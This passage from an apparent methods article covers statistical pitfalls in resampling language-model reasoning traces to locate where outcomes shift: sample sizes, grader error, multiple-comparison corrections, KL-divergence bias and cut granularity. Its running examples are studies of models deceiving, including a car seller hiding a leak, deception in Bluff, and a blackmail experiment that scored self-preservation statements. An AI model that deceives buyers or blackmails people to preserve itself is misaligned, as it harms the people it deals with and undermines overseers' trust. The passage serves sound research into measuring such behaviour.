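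These results mostly confirm that the software drew its samples properly, since independent draws follow the square-root law whatever the model. Many of the small rises and dips in curves from studies with 20 or 30 samples are noise. In *Forking Fast*, they faded as the sample count rose, leaving long smooth stretches and a few sharp changes.

The branching design needs a slightly different formula. It draws n continuations after each likely next token and weights the results by the tokens' probabilities, w, which the researcher knows exactly from the model's output. The variance is then

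Σ w² × p_w(1 − p_w) / n

where p_w is the outcome probability after that token. Suppose two next tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the outcome is equally likely after both. Thirty continuations from each cost as much as 60 plain continuations, but the estimate is only as precise as one from 37, because half of the samples went to a branch that hardly counts. Branching does better when the next token settles the matter. If the model always lies after one token and never after the other, the estimate has no sampling error at all.

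### A test with 10, 25 and 50 continuations

Merrill and Srivastava tested their choice of 50 continuations. They took 100 short deceptive traces in which a 7-billion-parameter model plays the card game Bluff, cut them after every sentence and drew 100 continuations from each prefix. Using the 100-sample estimates as the reference, they repeatedly drew random subsets of 10, 25 or 50 of these continuations and measured how far the smaller estimates fell from the reference. They also checked whether jumps of 0.3 or more in the reference appeared in the smaller estimates within one sentence of the same position. The "implied" column below is a correction that is not in their paper.

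| Continuations | Mean error against the reference | Estimates within 0.10 of the reference | Jumps recovered | Implied mean error against the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 59.8% | 74.0% | 0.109 |
| 25 | 0.058 | 81.2% | 88.2% | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.033 | 96.0% | 94.4% | 0.047 |

The correction is necessary because the smaller samples came out of the reference pool. A subset of 50 makes up half of the 100 continuations it is compared with, so the two share much of the same luck. A subset of all 100 would have shown no error whatever, even though a 100-sample estimate can easily be off by 0.05. When a researcher draws n continuations without replacement from a pool of N, the variance of the difference from the pool's average is

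p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N)

while the variance of the difference from the true value is p(1 − p)/n. The true error is thus larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − n/N), which is 1.05 for 10 continuations, 1.15 for 25 and 1.41 for 50.

The published figures show signs of this overlap. Going from 10 to 50 continuations should reduce the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but the reported error fell by a factor of 3.1. After the correction, the reduction is by a factor of 2.3.

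The shares within 0.10 are too high for the same reason. For a prefix at p = 0.5, about 95% of such 50-sample subsets fall within 0.10 of the reference under the normal approximation, but only 84% of fresh 50-sample estimates fall within 0.10 of the true value. The jump recovery rates have a further problem, because some of the reference's jumps may be partly noise, and a subset of the same continuations tends to reproduce that noise. The next section covers how often two neighbouring estimates differ by chance.

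Fifty continuations may be a sensible choice for finding jumps of 0.3, as the corrected mean error of about 0.05 is well below that size. But the test doesn't show that 50 samples do nearly as well as 100, because it compares overlapping samples, which understates the error. A fairer test would compare each small sample with a large reference drawn separately, as Bigelow and colleagues did in their main comparisons by removing the samples under test from the reference. Comparing two separate groups of equal size, as in their slope test, overstates the error of either group by a factor of 1.41 because both are noisy.

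### Graders that mislabel endings

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how each continuation ended. For math problems, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Macar and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each response amounted to blackmail, and such a grader can make mistakes.

Two numbers describe its mistakes. The sensitivity, Se, is the share of deceptive replies that the grader flags, and the specificity, Sp, is the share of honest replies that it leaves unflagged. As the sample grows, the flagged share settles not at p but at

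flagged share = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this as

flagged share = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

The last term is a floor that remains even if the model never lies. It is the same at every prefix, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one prefix from another, leaving

measured shift = (Se + Sp − 1) × true shift

The multiplier, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

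Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, checked a deception grader based on GPT-5-Nano against human labels and reported an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses. That score combines the share of deceptive responses caught with the share of flagged responses that were deceptive, so it does not give the specificity or J. Suppose a grader catches 89% of the deceptive replies and clears 89% of the honest ones, which makes J 0.78. In the car sale, this grader would turn the true rates of 0.28 and 0.82 into 0.33 and 0.75, and the shift of 0.54 into 0.42. It would also flag about 11% of the replies from a seller who never lied. Drawing 10,000 continuations would make the estimate of that 11% more precise but would not remove the error. A true shift of 0.35 would appear as 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3 that Merrill and Srivastava use.

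Grading each reply several times does little about this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared several graders with a human consensus on 60 dialogues and had each grader label every dialogue three times. The grader it chose, GPT-5.1, agreed with the humans 92.8% of the time and changed only one label on repetition. It repeated nearly all its errors, so a majority vote would have kept them. The paper also reports that the humans rejected 9.3% of the grader's "lie" labels. That figure cannot be used as 1 − Sp in the formula, because it is a share of the flagged replies rather than of the honest ones, and it would change with how common lies are.

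If Se and Sp are known, the researcher can solve the formula for p:

corrected estimate = (flagged share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which comes from Rogan and Gladen, and gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from estimating Se and Sp on a human-labelled calibration set. Dividing by J also increases the sampling noise, so with J = 0.78 and p = 0.5, the corrected estimate needs about 1.6 times as many continuations for the same precision.

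The human labels can easily limit precision more than the number of continuations does. If a calibration set contains 30 honest replies and the grader clears about 89% of them, the half-width on the specificity is about 0.11, more than the half-width from 100 continuations. Labelling another hundred replies would then help more than sampling another thousand continuations. Labelling error affects shifts less than levels, because the floor cancels and only the error in J remains.

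The correction also requires the grader to be equally accurate at both prefixes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions, where one grader had a J of 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's. Using one set of calibration labels for both models produced a negative estimate of the difference in accuracy, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was positive.

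Fiedler compared models rather than prefixes, but the same thing could happen within a trace. A grader that reads the reasoning as well as the reply might flag more honest replies once the reasoning mentions steering the buyer away from the engine, so that its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.80 between two prefixes. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a true p of 0.28 at both, the flagged share would rise from 0.29 to 0.40, although the seller's behavior had not changed. Showing the grader only the final reply removes this cause, but its accuracy could still differ between prefixes, since later ones may also lead to lies that are harder to spot.

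Merrill and Srivastava's rule-based labels avoid grader error, but the rule can still mislabel mistakes as deception. In their maze game, any advice that is not on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model gave it because it misread the map. Sampling more continuations would not distinguish these mistakes from deception.

When a bias of size b remains, the total error is roughly

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

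With a bias of b = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the root-mean-square error is 0.071 at 100 continuations and 0.056 at 400. The extra 300 continuations per prefix reduce the error very little, because the bias alone accounts for 0.05.

### Decoding settings

A study can also get a very precise estimate of the wrong p if its continuations use different sampling settings from the base trace. The chance of each next token depends on these settings, so p_k holds for only one set of them. It depends mainly on the temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied as it rises. Many studies also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability.

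Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for both the base traces and the resamples, to keep them comparable. They also compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 on grade-school mathematics problems with four models. The higher temperature spread the probability over more answers and, on average, delayed the point at which one answer took a lasting lead. Resampling at a higher temperature than the one that produced the base trace may therefore place the decisive moment too late.

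The settings can also change the length of the continuations, and therefore the budget. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, with a temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics. The average length rose from 2,043 to 2,445. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, but this is a difference of only four problems out of 60 and could be chance.

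*Forking Fast* deliberately mixes the two methods, generating the base trace greedily and sampling continuations at temperature 1.0. Its curves describe how the model would continue at temperature 1.0 from text it chose greedily. This quantity is well defined, but it is not the chance that a greedy run would end differently, since a greedy run has only one ending.

It is unclear which temperature Merrill and Srivastava used. The main text gives 0.7, but an appendix gives 0.5 as the value "used throughout the paper". When they tried both on 100 Bluff prefixes with the other settings unchanged, continuations averaged 459 reasoning tokens at 0.7 and 413 at 0.5, and the next sentences were more varied at 0.7. They did not compare deception rates in this trial, so the effect of temperature on p is unknown. Anyone adding new samples to their corpus would first need to find out which temperature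 produced it, for example by generating a few hundred continuations at each and comparing their lengths with the stored ones.

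## Telling a real shift between neighbouring prefixes from sampling noise

Each of the two estimates behind a shift has its own sampling error, and because the draws are independent, the two variances add up:

standard error of a shift = √(p_a(1 − p_a)/n + p_b(1 − p_b)/n)

Here p_a and p_b are the outcome probabilities at the earlier and later prefixes. When they are close, the standard error of the difference is about 1.41 times that of a single estimate. With 50 continuations per prefix and probabilities near one half, it is 0.10, so two prefixes with identical outcome probabilities will appear to differ by about 0.2 or more in one comparison out of twenty.

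In the car sale, the jump of +0.54 between sentences 30 and 40 has a standard error of 0.084, so it is more than six standard errors from zero. Its 95% range runs from 0.38 to 0.70. The later rise of +0.14 is less certain, at 2.3 standard errors. A researcher who had planned to test only that pair could call the rise significant at the 5% level. But it is one of four shifts in the table, and chance is more likely to produce a result this strong somewhere among four shifts than in a single shift chosen in advance.

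### How many continuations a shift needs

Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects a real shift of the size they care about at least 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's *power*. If nothing changed, the observed shift lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5% of studies, so the bar goes there. If the true shift is δ, the observed shift clears the bar in 80% of studies when δ lies 0.84 standard errors above it. This gives

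δ = 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) + 0.84 × √((p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b))/n)

where p̄ is the average of the two probabilities. Solving for n:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p_a(1 − p_a) + p_b(1 − p_b))]² / δ²

For a shift from 0.4 to 0.6, this is (1.386 + 0.583)² / 0.04, or about 97 continuations from each prefix. A shift from 0.45 to 0.55 needs about 390, because halving the shift quadruples the required sample. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* does the calculation in reverse, finding that with its 50 continuations per prefix, the smallest shift it could detect with 80% power in a single comparison was about 0.28 near the middle of the range and 0.17 near a probability of 0.1.

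These counts apply to one sentence in one trace. A study of *kinds* of sentences can spread its continuations across many sentences. In their résumé-screening experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, drew one continuation from each sentence, and grouped the sentences by meaning into 32 clusters per résumé. The average shift over a cluster of 400 sentences is about as precise as a shift measured with 400 continuations on each side of one sentence, but it doesn't measure the shift at any particular sentence.

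### Many comparisons in one trace

Cutting the car seller's reasoning after every sentence gives 60 comparisons between neighbouring prefixes, with the bare prompt as the first prefix. Even if the outcome probability never changed, testing each comparison at the 5% level would flag three of the 60 on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. This leaves 0.083% for each of the 60 tests and raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.34 standard errors. Detecting a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 then takes about 217 continuations per prefix instead of 97. The last two columns of the table show the compute needed to sample after every sentence of the 1,200-token car sale trace.

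| True shift | n, one planned comparison | n, corrected for 60 | Tokens, uncorrected | Tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 24 | 53 | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 43 | 96 | 1.5 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 97 | 217 | 3.5 million | 7.8 million |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | about 390 | about 870 | 14 million | 31 million |

The required sample per prefix grows slowly as comparisons are added. With 500 comparisons, detecting the shift from 0.4 to 0.6 takes about 278 continuations per prefix, 28% more than with 60 comparisons. The extra prefixes add far more to the total number of continuations than the stricter test does.

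The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false alarms as long as they make up a small share, such as 5%, of everything flagged. The researcher sorts the m comparisons from smallest to largest p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing changed), finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × its rank / m, and flags it and all those before it. The procedure helps most when a trace contains many real shifts. With only one or two, it is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

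*Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested the corrected and uncorrected approaches on simulated traces, using 50 continuations per prefix to judge whether each step moved the probability by more than 0.1.

| | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Flat traces with at least one false flag | 14% to 25% | at most 0.2% |
| Power for a jump of 0.15 | 18% to 19% | at most 1.3% |
| Power for a jump of 0.20 | 38% to 42% | at most 4.8% |
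| Power for a jump of 0.30 | 81% to 82% | at most 33% |

With 50 continuations per prefix, testing each step separately either raises many false alarms or misses most real shifts. The paper instead uses a change-point model, which combines samples from whole stretches of the trace.

### A false rise followed by a false fall

Every estimate in the middle of a trace enters two shifts:

shift into prefix k = p̂_k − p̂_(k−1)

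shift out of prefix k = p̂_(k+1) − p̂_k

Consecutive shifts, p̂_k − p̂_{k−1} and p̂_{k+1} − p̂_k, both use the estimate p̂_k, so an overestimate at prefix k raises the first shift and lowers the second by the same amount. If the three estimates are independent, the covariance of the two shifts is minus the variance of p̂_k. If the estimates are also equally noisy, the correlation is −0.5.

Suppose the car seller's true probability of hiding the leak is 0.50 at sentences 21, 22 and 23, but 31 of the 50 continuations from sentence 22 happen to hide it. If the estimates at sentences 21 and 23 are exactly right, the curve goes from 0.50 to 0.62 and back to 0.50. Sentence 22 would seem to have made the model more likely to hide the leak, and sentence 23 would seem to have reversed that. Someone who reads the two sentences will probably find wording that fits this explanation, although neither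 sentence changed the probability.

After a lasting shift, unlike a chance rise, later estimates stay at the new level. If the estimate rises suspiciously between sentences 21 and 22, a quick check is to compare the estimates at sentences 20 and 23. Neither was used to calculate the rise, so any sampling error behind it cannot carry over to this comparison. However, the check would wrongly dismiss a real change that the model reversed in the next sentence.

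### Why the largest shift is overstated

Researchers tend to report the largest shift in a trace, which usually overestimates the true shift because it is the largest of many noisy values. If the outcome probability stays at 0.5 throughout a 60-sentence trace, the largest observed rise between neighbouring prefixes still averages about 0.23 with 50 continuations per prefix. Over 500 tokens with 64 continuations each, it averages about 0.27.

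Reporting only shifts above a threshold also exaggerates their size. With 50 continuations per prefix, a true shift of 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6, is estimated at more than 0.3 about one time in seven, and those estimates average about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3, every study that reported this shift would overstate it by at least half.

This matters more when small shifts are common. In the deception traces of Merrill and Srivastava, about two thirds of the observed shifts above 0.1 were between 0.1 and 0.2, and only a small share exceeded 0.3. Noise can therefore push many moderate shifts over the threshold but few very large ones under it.

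*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured the overstatement. It split the 50 continuations from each prefix into random halves, used an ordinary significance test to flag steps in one half, and retested those steps in the other. Depending on the model and the outcome, only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again, and the measured effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size.

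Low power explains some of these failures, since a test with 25 continuations per prefix would often miss even a true shift of 0.3. It doesn't explain as well how often the shifts changed direction. A true shift of 0.2 would keep its direction in the second half about 90% of the time, while noise would do so about half the time. The flagged shifts kept their direction 51% to 69% of the time, so probably half or more of the flagged steps were noise.

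### A fixed threshold and an adaptive one

Merrill and Srivastava flag a sentence if the estimated probability of deception changes by more than 0.3 from the sentence before. They justify this threshold with the worst case for 50 continuations, where the standard error is 0.071 for each estimate and 0.10 for the difference between two estimates, so the threshold equals three standard errors of the difference.

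On a plateau near one half, chance alone produces a rise of more than 0.3 in about 0.09% of comparisons. With 60 comparisons per trace, that is one false rise in about twenty traces. The rate is lower in their data because they sampled only 14 or 15 sentences per trace, though their search returns to places where the estimates already look different, which could raise it somewhat. False rises are therefore probably a smaller problem for this rule than overestimates of how large the rises are.

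The fixed threshold also misses many real shifts. It detects a true shift of exactly 0.3 only about half the time, and reaches 80% power when the true shift is about 0.38. Near the ends of the scale, it misses changes far outside the noise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.27 is almost four standard errors at this sample count and would interest anyone studying rare deception, but it falls below the threshold.

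Ko and colleagues use a threshold that adapts to the noise. They call a token a *cliff* if the estimated chance of a correct answer falls across it by more than a fixed margin plus an allowance for sampling error:

observed drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × standard error of the drop

With 64 continuations per token, the smallest drop that can qualify ranges from 0.180 near the ends of the scale to 0.241 in the middle.

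The test's stated confidence is 95%, which means that a single token with a true drop of exactly 0.1 has a 5% chance of being called a cliff. The chance is lower when the true drop is zero. On a plateau near one half, the standard error is 0.088, so a false cliff requires the number of correct continuations to fall by at least 16 out of 64 from one token to the next. This happens by chance for about 0.3% of tokens, which still produces one or two false cliffs over 500 tokens. On a plateau near 0.9, the rate is more than ten times lower because the estimates vary less.

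The number of false cliffs depends on how many tokens in each trace have a success rate near one half. Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 1,610 traces, or 0.44 per trace, so most traces cannot have had 500 such tokens. But an average of about 70 per trace would be enough to make half of the cliffs false. Anyone could count these tokens using the published per-token success rates. False cliffs could also partly explain why many cliffs disappear when Ko and colleagues compare points several tokens apart.

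Raising the fixed margin from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the total to 202 cliffs and lowers the false-alarm rate for probabilities near one half to less than 0.01% per token. Ko and colleagues rejected this stricter rule because it missed many tokens that clearly triggered failures.

### Checking flagged shifts on fresh samples

The best way to check whether a shift is real is to sample a second set of continuations from the same two prefixes. Because the researcher did not use this set to choose the shift, the choice does not inflate the new estimate.

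Ko and colleagues ran this test on the first cliff in each trace, drawing 64 new continuations from just before the token and 64 from just after it. Across 21 incorrect grade-school traces from Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate fell from 0.60 before the token to 0.23 after it. The 95% range for the difference was 0.23 to 0.50, so these cliffs had a large effect on average. For Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, the rates were 0.38 and 0.36, but that comparison includes only four traces, and the 95% range for the difference was −0.08 to 0.13.

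The next table combines the published results across all three benchmarks, weighting each average by its number of traces. Every drop was at least 0.18 when the authors first detected it.

| Model | Mean fresh drop, incorrect traces | Mean fresh drop, correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 (48 traces) | 0.17 (26) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.29 (42) | 0.09 (14) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.27 (53) | 0.21 (16) |
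| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.19 (42) | 0.05 (16) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.11 (17) | 0.08 (12) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 (16) | 0.04 (17) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.13 (24) | 0.13 (15) |
| All models | 0.23 (242) | 0.11 (116) |

The cliffs are real on average, particularly in the Llama models, but the original estimates overstated many of them. Nine of the fourteen averages for individual models fall below 0.18, the smallest drop that could have qualified as a cliff. Drops are smaller in correct traces, probably because a trace with a large real drop usually ends in a wrong answer, so more of the cliffs in correct traces would be false alarms.

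These averages cannot show which cliffs are real. A mean drop of 0.13 could come from many drops of about that size, or from drops of 0.4 at a third of the cliffs and none at the rest.

Ko and colleagues also report that every incorrect trace, in every group, had at least one correct continuation among the 64 sampled afresh from before the cliff. They take this as a sign that removing the cliff token makes the problem solvable, but their detection rule nearly guarantees the result. A drop of at least 0.18 requires an estimated success rate of at least 0.18 before the cliff, and at that rate the chance that all 64 continuations fail is about three in a million.

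A fresh test needs few tokens because it covers only two prefixes. Suppose sampling after every sentence of the car sale suggests a shift at sentence 34. Drawing 400 new continuations from each of the prefixes ending just before and just after that sentence would take about 420,000 tokens, compared with 1.8 million for the original 60 prefixes at 50 continuations each. The confidence interval for the new estimate of the shift would have a half-width of at most 0.07. If the researcher tests several candidates this way, the correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover those candidates, not all 60 sentences.

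### Comparing whole answer distributions

A difference between two probabilities is enough when the outcome has two values. A mathematics problem can have many wrong answers, and a sentence can move the model from one wrong answer to another without affecting its chance of being right. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compare the full distribution of answers. For each sentence, their method has four steps:

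1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and draw 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence that the model writes itself.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and draw another 100.
3. Convert each replacement and the original sentence into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute their cosine similarity. Discard the continuations from step 1 whose replacement is too similar to the original, using a cutoff of 0.8.
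4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers of the remaining continuations and those from step 2.

The KL divergence is

D = Σ_a P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where P(a) is the share of the remaining continuations without the sentence that give answer a, and Q(a) is the share with the sentence. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With two outcomes, a move from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.081 and a move from 0.45 to 0.55 gives 0.020.

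The filter in step 3 removes replacements that only reword the original. Suppose half of the replacements for the car seller's sentence 34 mean the same as the original and lead to concealment 80% of the time, while the other half lead to it 40% of the time. Without the filter, the concealment rate before the sentence is 0.60 and the shift is 0.20. The filter lowers that rate to 0.40 and raises the shift to 0.40, which better reflects what the sentence contributes.

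The filter also shrinks the sample. Its cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity in the dataset, so it discards about half of the step 1 continuations overall, but the share varies by sentence. In the example, the filter raises the standard error of the shift from 0.063 to 0.080, a small increase given that it also doubles the effect. Where the earlier text largely determines what comes next, perhaps only 10 of the 100 replacements differ in meaning, which raises the standard error to 0.16. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates can be very noisy when fewer than about ten replacements remain.

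*Legibility is Not Interpretability* argues that KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that helps from one that harms, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate it. Macar and colleagues instead used a signed difference for yes-or-no hiring decisions.

### Why estimated KL is too high

KL divergence is never negative, so sampling errors cannot cancel out. If a sentence has no effect, the true divergence is zero, but two random samples will almost always differ a little and give a positive estimate. The size of this bias follows from an approximation for small differences:

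D ≈ ½ × Σ_a (P̂(a) − Q̂(a))² / Q(a)

With n continuations in each sample and no true change, the average of (P̂(a) − Q̂(a))² is 2Q(a)(1 − Q(a))/n. Substituting this and adding up over K possible answers gives

average estimated D when nothing changed ≈ (K − 1)/n

If the filter leaves n₁ continuations without the sentence and there are n₂ with it, the bias becomes ½ × (K − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The table assumes n₂ = 100.

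| Continuations left after filtering | Average estimate for a sentence with no effect, 2 answers | The same, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.220 |

With five answers and ten remaining continuations, a sentence that does nothing scores about 0.22 on average. That is more than twice the 0.081 for a real move from 0.4 to 0.6. (The approximation is rough for samples this small.)

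Subtracting the expected bias only partly helps. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) discusses the standard correction, (K − 1)/(2n), which is half the figure above because only one distribution is sampled. The paper finds this correction too crude for measuring divergence because it depends only on how many different outcomes occurred, not on how evenly they were distributed.

The formula also divides by zero when an answer appears without the sentence but never with it. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses a version that adds a constant to every count in the second sample. The constant can change the result a great deal. If one of five answers has a share of 10% without the sentence and appears in none of the 100 continuations with it, its term in the sum is 0.24 with a constant of 1 and 0.69 with a constant of 0.01.

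The bias does not undermine the main finding of Bogdan and colleagues, that planning sentences matter more than computations. Planning sentences scored higher even though the bias should favour computations. Computations have fewer replacements with a different meaning, so the filter leaves them with smaller samples, which should inflate their scores more.

The bias could have contributed to a result in the blackmail experiment of Macar and colleagues. Their stricter filter keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns. Plans, which received the highest scores, tend to return, so they may have had fewer qualifying continuations and a larger upward bias. Self-preservation statements scored about 0.001 to 0.003, below the 0.010 expected from noise alone with 100 continuations on each side and two common outcomes. Presumably nearly all of those continuations ended the same way, which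 makes the bias smaller. The low scores support the claim that these statements had little effect, but the gap between them and the plans may be partly an artefact of sample size.

A permutation test avoids the need for a bias formula. The researcher pools the continuations sampled with and without the sentence, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the divergence. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the divergence, including its bias, tends to be when the sentence makes no difference. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses such a test, with 10,000 shuffles and a Bonferroni correction, to check whether rewording medical cases changes a model's triage decisions. Noise differed so much between two models that the same measured change was significant for only one of them.

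The paper also compares each change with the effect of a paraphrase. Some changes exceeded sampling noise but were no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. A study that uses Bogdan and colleagues' filter can make a similar comparison using the continuations it discards because their replacement sentence means the same as the original. If the answers from those continuations differ from the answers after the original sentence as much as the answers from the kept continuations do, the sentence's wording may matter more than its meaning.

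## How finely to divide the trace

Each shift measures the effect of all the text between two cuts, which can range from a single token, such as a word or a digit, to a whole page. The distance between cuts also determines much of the compute needed, so the right unit is usually the largest one that still lets researchers answer their question.

### The possible units

| Unit | Typical length | What a shift shows |
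|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 token | the effect of one word, digit or punctuation mark |
| Fixed block | 4 to 32 tokens | roughly where the probability moved |
| Sentence | 15 to 30 tokens on average | the effect of one statement, plan or doubt |
| Paragraph | one or more sentences | the effect of a line of argument |
| Agent step | often over 1,000 tokens | the effect of a round of reasoning and the action that follows |

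Some changes can be pinpointed only by resampling at individual tokens. Bigelow and colleagues found in 2024 that resampling at a single token could lead to very different outcomes, even when the token was a punctuation mark. In a trace from Ko and colleagues, a model factorises 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, writing a 7 instead of a 3, and the chance of a correct answer collapses at that digit. A researcher resampling by sentence could detect the collapse but would attribute it to the whole calculation.

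Dividing the trace into tokens also shows whether a drop came from an unlucky sample. Ko and colleagues looked at 17 drops in Qwen3-8B traces where the sampled token was not the model's most likely one. When they substituted the most likely token, the chance of a correct answer rose in 15 of the 17.

Fixed-length blocks are the simplest unit. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cut the trace every 16 tokens, which requires no rules for finding sentence boundaries and makes the compute needed predictable. However, a block can begin halfway through one thought and end halfway through the next.

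Paragraphs often mix several kinds of reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the function of each piece of a trace, such as deriving a result or organising information. On 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of paragraph raised the share of pieces with a single function from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182, so a resampling study that draws the same number of samples from each piece would need about 1.6 times as many tokens.

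Dividing the trace only between agent steps hides the most detail. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that moves through a small grid world and writes about 120 sentences of reasoning before each move. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per move and forced the model to choose a direction. Its preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled. Cutting only between moves would have missed all of these changes.

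### Shifts add up

The shift across a block is exactly the sum of the shifts across its tokens, because every probability in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(p_(k+1) − p_k) + (p_(k+2) − p_(k+1)) + … + (p_(k+c) − p_(k+c−1)) = p_(k+c) − p_k

Dividing a trace coarsely adds no error to the measured net effect of a passage. A coarse study is also no noisier than a token-level study with the same sample count, because the net effect depends only on the estimates at the passage's two ends. But it misses any change that reverses within the passage.

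Suppose sentence 44 of the car seller's reasoning reads "I should tell them about the leak, but then they would walk away."

| Text added | Probability of hiding the leak | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (before the sentence) | 0.84 | |
| "I should tell them" | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| "about the leak," | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| "but then they" | 0.69 | +0.25 |
| "would walk away." | 0.83 | +0.14 |

Halfway through the sentence, the probability has fallen by 0.40. By the end it has recovered almost completely, so a sentence-level study would record a shift of −0.01. That figure correctly measures what the whole sentence contributed, but it would mislead someone looking for a place to intervene. Restarting the model at the comma would produce an honest reply 56% of the time, compared with 16% when restarting before the sentence.

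Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure such reversals by comparing the net change with the path length, the sum of the sizes of all the shifts. Here the path length is 0.79 and the net change 0.01. Path lengths from studies with different spacings aren't comparable, because coarser cuts can only shorten the path. Sampling noise also lengthens it. With 16 continuations per prefix, as in their study, two estimates differ by about 0.14 on average where the true value stays near 0.5. Over the 38 steps of a 600-token trace, noise alone would add more than 5 to the path length, while the net change can't exceed 1.

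The KL divergences of the parts do not add up to the KL divergence of the whole. A move in probability from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.081, but the steps from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 give only about 0.020 each. Dividing the same text more finely can therefore make every part look less important.

### Testing blocks against single tokens

Ko and colleagues tested whether they could have saved compute by sampling at wider intervals. They divided their 1,610 traces into blocks of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens and compared the success rates at the two ends of each block. They flagged a block if the success rate dropped by more than their usual threshold, and counted it as a hit if it contained one of the 709 cliffs from the token-level analysis. Recall is the share of cliffs found, and precision is the share of flagged blocks that contained a cliff. The last column is their 4,047 GPU-hours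 divided by the block size, a rough estimate of what each design would have used.

| Block size | Recall | Precision | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100% (by definition) | 100% (by definition) | 4,047 |
| 4 tokens | 40.7% | 60.2% | 1,010 |
| 8 tokens | 37.9% | 60.8% | 510 |
| 16 tokens | 35.9% | 62.1% | 250 |
| 32 tokens | 34.5% | 62.3% | 130 |

Ko and colleagues conclude that blocks can't locate cliffs precisely enough, since even the smallest blocks miss most of them. That is fair for a study of single tokens. For most other purposes, it is more useful to know that recall falls little as the blocks get larger. Going from 4 to 32 tokens cuts the computation by a factor of eight and lowers recall by only six percentage points. A lasting drop in the success rate is visible at any of these block sizes. Most of the missed cliffs had vanished within four tokens, either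 because the success rate recovered or because the drop was never real.

### Errors in the token-level labels

A simple argument shows that many of the 709 cliffs were not real. Suppose the model gives the token it writes a probability of q. The success probability before that token is an average over everything the model could have written there:

p_before = q × p_after + (1 − q) × p_other

where p_other is the success probability after the alternatives. Rearranging gives

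drop = p_before − p_after = (1 − q) × (p_other − p_after)

which can't be larger than 1 − q. If the model was 99% certain to write a token, that token can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01.

Ko and colleagues call a cliff "deterministic" if the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Their percentages for the seven models work out to about 207 such cliffs, or 29% of the total. Each had an estimated drop of at least 0.18, nearly all of which must have been sampling noise.

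The true number of false cliffs is probably higher. Tokens this predictable make up 64% to 78% of the traces, depending on the model. If noise produces false cliffs at the same rate among the other tokens, there would be about 290 false cliffs, or two fifths of all cliffs. The differences between models fit this explanation. Deterministic cliffs are 9% to 22% of the total in the three Llama models and 30% to 48% in the other four, and the Llama cliffs also replicated best on fresh samples.

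Ko and colleagues treat deterministic cliffs as a real type of failure. They point out that when they gave one Qwen3 model the text before another's deterministic cliff, it nearly always favoured the same token. But two related models would agree at most positions where one of them gives a token 99% probability. They also found that training models to avoid deterministic cliffs improved accuracy less than training on the other types, as one would expect if those cliffs were mostly noise.

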